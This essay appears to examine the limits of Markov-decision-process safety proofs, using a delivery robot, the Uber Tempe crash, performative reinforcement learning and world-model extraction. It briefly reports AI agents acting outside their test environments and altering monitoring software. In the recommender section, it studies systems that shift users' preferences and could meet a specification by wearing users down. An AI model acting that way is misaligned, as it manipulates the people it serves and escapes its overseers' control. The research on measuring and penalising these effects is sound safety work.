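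The theorem is about an agent's own actions, but the same product describes any search for a missing item, including a series of meetings at which engineers look for hazards that their model omits. If the chance that the t-th meeting finds the last hazard falls as 1/(t + 1)², then however many meetings they hold, they will more likely than not still have missed it. If the chance stays at one in a hundred, they will eventually find it if they keep meeting. Nobody knows which curve describes the search for hazards on a real footpath. Even in their own setting, Halpern and colleagues treat D, the chance of discovery, as the decision maker's subjective probability.

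### Why a learner can wait and a proof cannot

URMAX extends an earlier algorithm, RMAX, which also doesn't need a complete list of states. RMAX assumes that any action it has not tried often enough in a given state earns the maximum reward, so it keeps trying such actions. Its proof requires a set number of trials of each action in each state. For a world the size of the footpath model, with four states, a horizon of two steps, a top reward of 1 and ε = 0.1, the robot would have to drive on with a person nearby about 32.8 million times. This is a worst-case figure, and a practical learner would need far fewer trials. The larger problem is that the guarantee covers long-run average reward, in which early losses become negligible, while the footpath requirement of at most 0.002 applies to every trip, including the first.

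A learner that meets a dog can then add "dog" to its states. A proof finished before deployment covers the dog only if somebody had already included it in the model. Engineers can extend the model after the encounter and run the verifier again, much as Gross did when he added a third job to the taxi, but the new proof covers only later trips. If the first dog caused a collision, the old proof failed on the event it was supposed to exclude. Halpern and colleagues' remark that unknown states are easy to handle is therefore true of learning but not of verification in advance.

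### A state called "unexpected event"

One extra state could stand for everything nobody thought of. Wing (2001), in *Modeling Unpredictable or Random Environments*, describes a traditional technique in which the engineer adds a "fault" state and lets an "unexpected event" lead to it from every other state. This makes the list of states complete by definition. But if the event is nondeterministic, a proof has to allow for it at every step, and the verifier will almost always return "no". The other traditional technique is to state the conditions under which the model applies and guarantee nothing when those conditions don't hold. Wing found neither satisfying, because engineers want to know that a system behaves correctly under normal, highly likely conditions. That requires probabilities, so she was looking into MDPs. Her colleagues were very sceptical, and she wondered whether this was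 because no one knows where the probabilities come from.

The footpath example shows how much depends on one such number. Add a fifth state, "unexpected event", which occurs with probability e per trip, and assume the worst, that it always ends in a collision. The remaining trips have the old collision probability of 0.001, so the requirement becomes

(1 − e) × 0.001 + e ≤ 0.002,

which holds only if e is at most about 0.001. The modeller has no data for e before deployment, and a proof that was previously a matter of arithmetic now rests on it. If only one unexpected event in ten ended in a collision, the requirement would allow e to be about 0.01, but then the modeller also has to justify the one in ten.

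The best answer to this objection is to measure e. If a robot makes 3,000 trips in a row without an unlisted event, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that e is below 0.001. A delivery company could run that many trips. The calculation assumes that future trips will resemble the recorded ones and that somebody would have recognised an unlisted event. The robot also has to make the trips before anyone can establish the limit, and a limit of one in a hundred million would require about 300 million trips without an unlisted event.

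The designer also has to choose a policy for the catch-all state "unexpected event", and the same policy has to serve for a dog, a flood and a parade. The robot must detect that it has entered the state, which is a separate problem discussed later. A test car in Arizona had a catch-all category in its software, and the designers had chosen a bad policy for it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software recorded.

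The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was generally to drive along that lane. The system assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as standing still. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk either, but it might still predict a crossing from the person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions.

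| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
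| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors had tracked the woman for more than four seconds before the software predicted a path that put her fully in the car's way. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road, and each class it assigned came with a wrong prediction of how she would move. By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such an emergency, the system was designed to suppress braking for one second, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres, and to rely on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit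 the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors, so the gaps in the software's model only partly explain the crash. The gaps were still large. The design did not include jaywalking as a possible goal, and it assumed that any object in its catch-all "unknown" class would stay where it was. A safety proof that used the same classes and goals to model the street could have succeeded without covering a person who crosses in the middle of a block.

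Tempe is weak evidence that some states are impossible to list, because Uber knew about jaywalking and had left it out of the software. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course simulated them with motorised dummies. The NTSB considered jaywalking a risk that anyone testing in a city should anticipate. The case does show that long experience of an event does not put it into a model, which also weakens the hope that 3,000 uneventful trips would settle the value of e. Somebody has to recognise that the event matters and write it down. Uber did so after the fatal crash, adding mid-block crossing as a possible goal and making the software keep an object's past positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the same night, the revised system identified the woman as a pedestrian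 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her.

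## The case that no faithful model exists: the agent changes its environment

Suppose the footpath model includes every relevant state, even dogs and burst pipes, and all its probabilities were measured correctly. The proof can still fail later, because the measurements were taken before people knew the robot, and people may treat a familiar robot differently.

In the model, a person comes near the robot on one trip in ten. After a few months of daily deliveries, people in the neighbourhood have learned that the robot always slows down and, if necessary, stops. Commuters no longer wait for it to pass, and children walk up to it. A person now comes near on three trips in ten. As calculated earlier, that rate gives a collision probability of 0.003, above the limit of 0.002. The robot's software has not changed, and the figure of 0.1 was correct when the author measured it.

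### An environment that depends on the policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) formalizes this problem by replacing the single MDP with a function M that maps each policy π to the MDP that results when the agent deploys it, M(π). The states and actions stay the same, but the transition and reward functions depend on π. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave until the street no longer matches what the car's designers expected.

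In an ordinary MDP, the best policy is simply the one with the highest expected reward. Here the phrase can mean two things:

- A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in M(π), the environment that π has created.
- A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment that it creates itself.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with a single state and two actions, a and b. If the agent chooses a with probability θ, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a positive number below 1/4. An agent that always chooses b has θ = 0, so both actions pay 1/2. It can't gain by switching, and its policy is stable. For other values of θ, the average reward per step is

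θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ).

This is highest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + ε/8. With ε = 0.2, the mixed policy yields 0.525 per step and the stable one 0.5. But the mixed policy is not stable, because under it b yields 0.55 and a yields 0.45, so an agent that takes these rewards as fixed will switch to always choosing b. The environment then changes in response, and the agent ends up with 0.5 per step.

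A safety proof can go wrong in the same way. Engineers prove that π meets the requirement in the environment they measured, which reflects whatever policy was running at the time, or no robot at all. But the people on the footpath need π to meet the requirement in M(π). The engineers can measure again after people adapt and repeat the proof, but if the new proof fails and they change the robot, people adapt again. The table compares three versions of the delivery robot, each more careful than the last, assuming that people come closer to a more careful robot.

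| Version | Collisions per meeting | Meetings per trip when measured | Proved collision probability | Meetings per trip after people adapt | Actual collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Second | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Third | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 0.6 | 0.0018 |

All three proofs succeed, but only the third robot stays within 0.002 once people are used to it. The engineers can then measure the rate of 0.6, repeat the proof and leave the robot unchanged. If the company also keeps retraining the robot for faster deliveries, the certificate stays valid only if retraining no longer changes the policy, that is, if the policy is performatively stable. The verifier still has to check the policy at the stable point, because a reckless policy can also be the most profitable one in the environment it creates.

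### Whether retraining settles down

In repeated retraining, a company deploys a policy, observes how the environment responds, then computes and deploys the best policy for the new environment. Mandal and colleagues prove that this process converges to a stable policy if the environment does not react too strongly. They measure the difference between any two policies by how often each takes every action in every state. They then assume that the resulting transition functions differ by at most a constant ε_p times that difference, and the reward functions by at most ε_r times it. If the environment reacts more abruptly, there may be no stable policy.

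The theorem also requires a change to the agent's objective. The new objective penalizes the agent, with weight λ, for concentrating on a few combinations of state and action, which keeps it from overreacting to each change. For example, with four states, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that do not react to the agent's policy and ε_p = 0.01, λ must exceed 192,000, although the total discounted reward is at most 10 if the reward at each step is at most 1. An agent trained with that penalty would practically ignore its rewards. This is a worst-case bound. In a simulated grid world where other agents could override the learner's moves, retraining converged with λ = 1 when the other agents adjusted smoothly, but not when they responded too sharply.

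Nobody knows ε_p for a real footpath. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, calls such assumptions "hard to verify" and notes that they can fail when other agents switch abruptly to their own best response. The paper drops the assumption and lets the learner pick a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. Such a mixture can always reach local stability, meaning that no small change to the policy looks worthwhile, but in some environments every mixture leaves a better policy further away. The local test weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, so it can miss an alternative whose advantage lies in rarely visited states, which may be the ones that matter most for a safety proof.

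A stable policy may still earn less than the best possible policy, as the one-state example shows. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time method for reaching a performatively optimal policy. The algorithm shifts the current policy slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and measures what each version earns in the environment it creates. It repeats this for many directions and uses the differences to update the policy. The guarantee requires an environment that reacts smoothly and a penalty term strong enough to outweigh the reaction. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of evaluations by about 16.

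Evaluations are easy to run in a simulator, but on a footpath each one would mean deploying a slightly different robot and waiting for people to get used to it. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. Since "collision" is a state in the footpath model, this assumption requires every policy to result in collisions at least that often.

### How road users respond to automated vehicles

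Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, studied cut-ins, in which a driver changes lanes just in front of another car. In 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's cars, they found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
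| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, lead car at 40 to 65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

A traffic model fitted only to encounters between human drivers would therefore get the gaps in front of a Waymo car wrong. The difference may not make the road more dangerous, because the very shortest gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo car. Some drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, while others may have judged correctly that it brakes reliably. The study compares two kinds of car during the same period and doesn't follow drivers over time, so it can't show that they learned to cut in more closely. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars plan for an extra buffer of at least 2 metres. But adding that buffer changes the car's policy, and drivers may respond to the new policy too.

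Other research also suggests that drivers behave differently around automated vehicles. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones. It also cites a finding that drivers behaved differently only when they could see that a vehicle was automated. If that is generally true, a manufacturer could reduce the response by making its automated cars look like ordinary ones, and a model of the street would have to include the cars' appearance.

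Studies that follow the same people over time are smaller. In *Over time and under pressure*, published in April 2026, 30 pedestrians crossed in front of automated vehicles in virtual reality. In their second session they started crossing 31 per cent earlier than in the first and looked at the vehicle 59 per cent less. If people on the footpath did the same, the robot would meet more of them and they would be paying less attention, so the collision probability per meeting might rise as well. Some of the change may reflect practice with the headset, in a setting where no vehicle can hurt anyone.

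In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to cross repeatedly for 20 minutes at a public crossing used by working robotaxis. Their trust in automated vehicles rose. People who reported more careless habits as pedestrians also trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the car responded safely when these people made mistakes, which gave them further evidence that it would. This is close to the mechanism in the footpath example, but the study reports questionnaire scores, not whether anyone began to cross more riskily.

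*Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles* (Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth, 2022) found little change in how safe people felt crossing in front of an "automated" car, which in fact had a hidden driver. In three sessions over five days, participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. When the "automated" car gave way, the average safety score of the 17 people analysed rose from 0.80 to 0.83 and then 0.86, which was not statistically significant. The score for the ordinary car rose significantly, from 0.70 to 0.84, so practice with the task may explain much of the change. With so few people, the experiment can't rule out a modest response to automation.

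There is fairly good evidence that drivers treat automated cars differently, but only thin evidence that people keep changing their behavior as they gain experience. None of these studies measured anything like the tripling of encounters in the footpath example. But the footpath robot fails once encounters slightly more than double, from 0.1 to just over 0.2 per trip, and a proof with less margin would fail after a smaller change.

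### Recommender systems and changing preferences

Adaptation can affect what people want as well as what they do. Mandal and colleagues give recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts people see, as another example of a policy that changes its environment. They note that these systems repeatedly change who uses a platform and how people use it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines how recommender systems change users' preferences. It focuses on systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period, because these can increase engagement by making users easier to satisfy. Suppose a system makes one recommendation a week for 50 weeks, and a user clicks on half of a varied selection. That gives 25 clicks on average. The system could instead spend the first ten weeks recommending material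 the user clicks on only 30 per cent of the time. If this gradually creates a taste for the material and the click rate is 80 per cent for the remaining 40 weeks, the average total is 3 + 32 = 35 clicks. Maximising clicks over all 50 weeks therefore favours this strategy, while maximising only the next week's clicks does not.

Carroll and colleagues wanted designers to estimate such shifts before deployment. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then penalised shifts that went too far from a set considered safe, such as the changes users would undergo without the system's influence. In simulated experiments, the model predicted the shifts well, and recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulation while still attracting clicks. Because the simulated users followed rules the researchers had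 written, the experiments show that a system can have this incentive and that a learned model can detect it, but not how far real people's tastes would move.

Changes in users' preferences also complicate verification, because the safety specification may refer to what users want. Suppose it requires that users object to at most one recommendation in a hundred. A recommender can meet this requirement by choosing better material, or by wearing users down until they stop objecting. The proof would succeed in both cases, although the designers intended only the first.

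### Putting the response into the state

A defender of MDPs can reply that the formalism can handle this case. If people's behaviour depends on their experience of the robot, the modeller can add that experience to the state, and the transition function of the larger model then stays fixed. An earlier fix for robots that learn took the same approach, adding the other robot's memory to the state.

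*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) develops a framework that suits this reply. In each round, the new transition function depends on the deployed policy and on the previous round's transition and reward functions. The paper's assumptions ensure that the environment settles if the company keeps the same policy. For the footpath, one could assume that the meeting rate moves a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.3 each month. Starting at 0.1, it rises to 0.15, then 0.1875, then 0.216. If the state includes the meeting rate, a model checker would find before deployment that the robot breaks its requirement in the third month.

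The reply is mathematically correct, but the modeller now needs a law describing how people respond. Suppose that each month the meeting rate instead moves five-ninths of the remaining distance to 0.19. It is again 0.15 after one month, but the collision probability never exceeds 0.0019 and the robot stays safe indefinitely. The two laws first differ in the second month, when the rate is 0.1875 under the original law and 0.172 under the new one. The company would need about 2,400 trips that month to measure the rate with a 95 per cent margin of error as small as this difference. A busy company could make that many trips, but it would learn the law only for the robot it had already deployed. To approve a new policy in advance, a verifier has to know how people will respond to a robot they have not yet encountered.

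Researchers have begun to look for such laws. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues used a driving simulator to fit a linear rule for how human drivers respond to an automated car (*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, 2026). The rule captured how drivers accelerated. But their responses differed significantly depending on whether the car yielded, did not yield or reacted to them, so a rule fitted to one of the car's policies may poorly predict their responses to another.

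A company can also measure the changed environment instead of predicting it. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) takes this approach to electricity grids, where operators check whether the network could survive the loss of any single component. A fast approximate model decides which cases can skip the full check, and a certificate based on past data limits how often it skips a dangerous one. That limit can fail when conditions change. If the controller causes the change, a statistical correction requires the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each case, which nobody knows. The proposed method therefore takes fresh samples from the grid in operation and runs the full check on them. This is possible because engineers can calculate how losing a power line would affect the rest of the network, whereas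 they have no comparable way to calculate what a pedestrian will do.

New measurements also arrive only after deployment, so a certificate based on them needs regular renewal. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accepts this and proposes "continuous assurance cases", in which each safety claim stays linked to its evidence and assumptions, and new operating data can strengthen or overturn it. A change in the environment can invalidate the data behind a safety threshold without making the system dangerous. For the footpath robot, a rise in meetings from 0.1 to 0.15 would be harmless in itself, but it would show that the old figure no longer holds.

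### The agent as part of its environment

All the models discussed so far separate the agent from its environment. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant argue that no such boundary exists in the real world. They contrast a real agent with someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, sees it through a screen, acts on it through buttons, and could in principle hold a complete model of it. A real agent is made of the same material as its surroundings, which can damage or alter it. It is also smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't store a complete model of that world, let alone one that includes itself.

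The delivery robot's policy, for example, runs on a processor inside the robot. On a hot day the processor may slow down to avoid overheating, so that the command to brake arrives half a second late. The action in the policy table is still "slow down", but the robot drives on. If the robot runs a more demanding vision program whenever people are near, the policy itself heats the processor when a late brake is most dangerous. The verification procedure that Seshia and colleagues describe takes the system and its environment as separate inputs, but here each affects the other.

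For a simple robot, this is mostly an ordinary engineering problem. Manufacturers can measure how a processor behaves when it is hot and add its temperature to the state. As with the two delivery robots, an outside verifier can also hold a model too large for the robot's own memory. The broader reply, that a model always exists, relies on a proof that even an embedded agent faces a POMDP, though an infinite one.

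The boundary of the model is harder to draw for an agent that writes and runs software, because its actions can change the files, permissions and monitoring programs on the computer that runs it. The modeler has to decide how much of that computer, and of the networks it can reach, to include in the states. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their test environments.

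## The reply that a model always exists and can be learned

Several objections in the earlier sections were answered by adding whatever was missing to the state, such as a second robot's memory or people's experience of the robot. Defenders of MDPs can go further and put everything that has happened so far into the state. A model then exists for any environment, and machine learning might be able to obtain it. A recent theorem implies that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent already contains a model of its environment.

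### The whole history as the state

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines a history as the sequence of observations and actions up to the present. Any process can be turned into an MDP by treating every possible history as a state. If the agent has history h, takes action a and observes o, its next state is h with a and o added to the end. The probability of this transition is the probability of observing o after h and a. It depends only on the current state and action, because the current state contains the agent's entire past.

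The construction can represent robot B, which learned to give way less often, because the collision probabilities before and after the change now belong to different states. It even weakens the objection about unlisted states, because the modeller lists sensor readings instead of things in the world. A one-megapixel camera that records 24 bits per pixel can produce 2^24,000,000 different images. That list is finite, and it includes images of loose dogs and street parades, although nobody has labelled them. (The safety specification would still need a rule for deciding which images show a collision.)

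In the history model, no state recurs, because every step makes the history longer. In the four-state footpath model, 10,000 trips produce about 1,000 visits to "person near", and an engineer can count how many ended in a collision. In the history model, each of those encounters is a separate state with one observed outcome, so counting gives an estimate of either 0 or 1. More data doesn't help. Even with only four possible observations and two actions, there are about 4.3 billion histories of ten steps, and the robot experiences only one of them.

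The engineer can start a new history with each trip so that short histories recur. But this assumes that earlier trips don't affect later ones, which is false if people remember the robot. A more careful method merges histories that lead to the same predictions. Nayebi defines a test as a planned sequence of actions together with a set of possible observations. Two histories can share a state if every test has the same probability of success after both. To apply this rule exactly, the engineer must already know these probabilities. In practice, someone decides which differences between histories are unimportant, just as the designer of a four-state model does.

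A model built from observed behaviour also has gaps. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) builds one kind of environment model only from histories that the agent and its environment produce together. Any other history leads to a dead-end symbol that repeats for ever. Such a model can't predict what would happen if a new policy took an action that the old policy never took, which a verifier needs to know before approving the new policy.

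### An agent inside the Game of Life

The history construction works from the agent's side of the agent-environment boundary. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the world and places the agent inside it, which suits the objection that a real agent is part of its environment.

Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The same rule applies everywhere, a property Lewandowski and colleagues call uniform locality. Life is also computationally universal, meaning that a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation. A finite patch of cells can therefore act as an agent, with some cells serving as its memory, some as its input and some as its output. The same rule updates the agent's cells and the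 rest of the grid.

From the agent's point of view, the rest is a POMDP. The state is the colouring of the whole grid, the observation is the colouring of the input cells, the action is the colouring of the output cells, and the transition function is the rule of Life. Only finitely many cells can be non-blank at a time, so the set of possible states is countably infinite, meaning that the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule is deterministic, and events look random to the agent only because it can't see most of the grid.

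The proof's one condition is that, for some number of steps k, the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the agent's memory within k steps. In Life, these cells form a ring k cells thick around the memory. If a moving pattern could pass through a gap in the ring and flip a memory cell, the agent's memory would change without any observation, and no policy based on memory and observations would describe the agent.

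The delivery robot whose processor slows down on a hot day has such a gap, because heat reaches the processor without passing through the camera. Its designer can close the gap by counting everything that crosses the robot's casing as an observation. That is enough to prove that a POMDP exists, but writing it down then requires describing heat, vibration and radio interference as well as camera images.

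The result therefore supports the claim that a POMDP exists, provided the physical world resembles such a grid, but it doesn't show that anyone can write the POMDP down. Life's transition function can be stated in a sentence or two, but predictions also depend on the cells' starting colours. The colour of one cell 100 steps from now can depend on 40,401 cells today, and its colour after 1,000 steps can depend on about four million. A verifier who can't inspect all those cells needs a probability for each starting pattern, and the proof doesn't provide any. On a real street, the verifier also lacks a usable rule for how people move.

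The POMDP is also infinite, so the modeller must cut the grid down before solving one linear equation per state. Locality helps, because a trip of k steps depends only on cells within k steps of the robot. In the physical world, the speed of light sets a similar limit. Nothing more than 36 million kilometres away can affect a two-minute trip, so in principle the modeller could leave out the rest of the universe. A useful boundary would have to be much closer, and choosing it means judging what might matter. Lewandowski and colleagues themselves use their result to argue that the environment always exceeds the capacity of any agent inside it.

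### Extracting a model from a capable agent

If nobody can write the model by hand, perhaps a trained agent has already learned it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind about agents that can pursue many goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest one. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the policy of such an agent alone, one can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

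|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, an examiner offers the agent bets. Suppose the footpath robot returns to work after every collision, and P is the probability that an encounter ends in a collision. The examiner gives the robot a goal with two branches: have at most k collisions in 1,000 encounters, or have more than k. The robot's first action commits it to one branch. If P is 0.01, the second branch is the better bet when k is 2, and the first is better when k is 30. A competent robot switches near k = 10, and dividing that value by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.01 for P. The examiner needs only the robot's first action for each k, so nobody has to run the encounters.

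If people come near on one trip in ten, the footpath requirement of 0.002 per trip allows a collision probability of at most 0.02 per encounter. To tell 0.01 from 0.02, the examiner needs an error below 0.01. With δ = 0.1, the bound guarantees this if the agent is competent at goals with about 221 sub-goals. For an event with a true probability of one in a million, guaranteeing an error of at most one in a million requires competence at goals with about 2.2 million sub-goals. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn rare transitions. They also prove, in a second theorem, that an agent that optimizes only for the next step need not contain any model.

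The experiment used a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method therefore works better in a small world than the theorem guarantees.

The theorem has four assumptions about the environment, and each removes one of the difficulties that a street presents.

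| Assumption | Meaning | What it leaves out on the footpath |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | The states and actions form a finite set | New kinds of object or event |
| Stationary | Transition probabilities never change | People who get used to the robot, and rivals that learn |
| Communicating | The agent can get from any state to any other | A fatal collision |
| Fully observed | The agent sees the whole state | Whether a pedestrian is paying attention |

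The communicating assumption is especially hard to justify for safety, because the events that a safety specification most needs to exclude are often irreversible. A defender could enlarge the state to make changing behaviour stationary, but a state that records an ever longer past is neither finite nor communicating. Using the theorem as evidence that streets have learnable models therefore assumes most of what is in dispute. Richens and colleagues don't use it that way. They write that our ability to learn accurate models is "fundamentally limited by the openness of real-world systems", and conclude that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it.

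### Hidden states and limited competence

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumption of full observation, with results that at first seem to conflict. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin for every bet could reach δ = 1/2 and reveal nothing. The paper then shows that the result holds even if the agent can't see the true state, and even in a world where every state looks the same.

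Cifuentes explains why this is less surprising than it sounds. The goals have no time limit, so after placing its bet the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. The only skill it needs is judging which branch is more likely. The goals also refer to the true hidden states, so the agent may achieve one without finding out. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could be optimal without having learned any transition probabilities. To state the goals, an examiner applying the theorem to a footpath must therefore already have a list of the hidden states, such as "attentive" and "distracted".

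Nayebi defines goals under partial observability in terms of observations and reaches the more cautious conclusion. To perform well on average, an agent must remember whatever distinguishes histories with clearly different predictions on the tests. This performance is not enough to identify the underlying transition function without further assumptions, because different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. Such an agent's model covers what its tasks have tested and may omit a hazard that never affected them.

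Competence is also uneven. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent that acts only on the current state exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose certifying individual transitions instead of the whole model. In a 625-cell maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and write on paper, with both objects on uncertified transitions.

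To decide which transitions to certify, however, their algorithm needs the true transition probability or a good estimate of it from a simulator, logged data or measurement. Lu, Wu and colleagues also show that behaviour alone is not enough, because when an agent performs badly in the real world, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. They limit their guarantees to transitions that someone can check in a trusted test environment. A verifier can therefore use extraction to audit what a robot has learned about known hazards, but still needs independent knowledge of the street.

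### Learning an explicit model

A program can also learn the model directly and write it in a form that people can read. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that people use the term "world model" loosely, and some of the systems it covers generate future observations without stating any rules. The OneLife system in *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad et al., 2025) produces a transition function in Python, which is closer to what a verifier needs.

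OneLife learns a survival game in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model plays a single game, with only a general idea of the genre and instructions to discover as many rules as possible. For each change between steps, the system prompts a language model to write a small law with a precondition and an effect, such as that a zombie near the player tends to move closer. Many of these laws are wrong. The system then weights each law by how well it predicts the recorded changes, which pushes the weights of bad laws towards zero.

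Khan and colleagues tested 23 game mechanics, and OneLife beat its strongest baseline on 16 of them. It also correctly predicted which of two plans would work better in all three planning tests. In one test, the better plan was for a weak player to make a sword before fighting two zombies. But when OneLife had to rank 7 to 11 candidate next states, one true and the rest impossible, it ranked the true one first only 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent for the baseline and 8.5 per cent for random guessing. A model that often ranks an impossible event above the real one may still be useful for choosing between plans, but it can't support a proof about how the game will behave.

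The game was also much easier to model than a street. Khan and colleagues rebuilt it so that one text file contains everything that determines the next state, with no hidden variables. A correct program for the transition function exists, so they could check every prediction, generate impossible alternatives and write a test for every achievement in the game. The learned traffic simulators described earlier have no such program to be checked against. OneLife also treats the features of the next state as independent given the current state and action, which would be wrong for a parent and child who step off the kerb together.

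A physical system with simpler behaviour is a better example for the reply. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), a program learned to heat and cool three simulated buildings. It cut emissions by 31 per cent compared with a rule-based controller in one building, but produced higher emissions than that controller in the other two. After only three hours of initial data collection, the program could start controlling the buildings well and keep learning as it went, yet its model was noticeably more accurate than an untrained network only after 72 hours of data collection. Success at a task is therefore weak evidence that the model behind it is accurate enough for a proof.

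Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes combining learning and verification more closely. When an agent meets something new, a language model would write a candidate model in a language such as PRISM's, a model checker would test it against the specification, and the language model would revise it. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut, and its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. A model checker can find a contradiction between the model and the specification, but it can't detect a hazard that is missing from both. Delgrange suggests marking such rarely visited routes as uncertified, and concedes that even the best world model cannot anticipate every new configuration of an open world.

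### Two forecasts

Whether learned models will eventually become good enough depends partly on how the complexity of the world compares with the growth of computing power. Jeen contrasts two hypotheses about this, both from 2024. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis is that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and must always act on a limited understanding of it. Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

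Javed and Sutton expect the world to stay too big for an agent to model fully, even as computers improve. Better computers come with better sensors, which record more detail for a model to explain. They also run more complicated agents, which become part of other agents' environments. Choosing moves almost at random may be enough to simulate a Go beginner, but simulating the champion program AlphaZero requires reproducing its whole policy. On a footpath, better computers help robot A model its surroundings but also make robot B harder to model.

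Huh and colleagues observe that the internal representations of vision and language models grow more alike as the models get larger. They offer three reasons: fewer functions can solve many tasks than can solve one, larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution, and deep networks tend towards simple explanations of their data. If the convergence continues, a model trained on enough data might approximate the process that generates the data, and an agent trained inside that model could move to the real world without further training.

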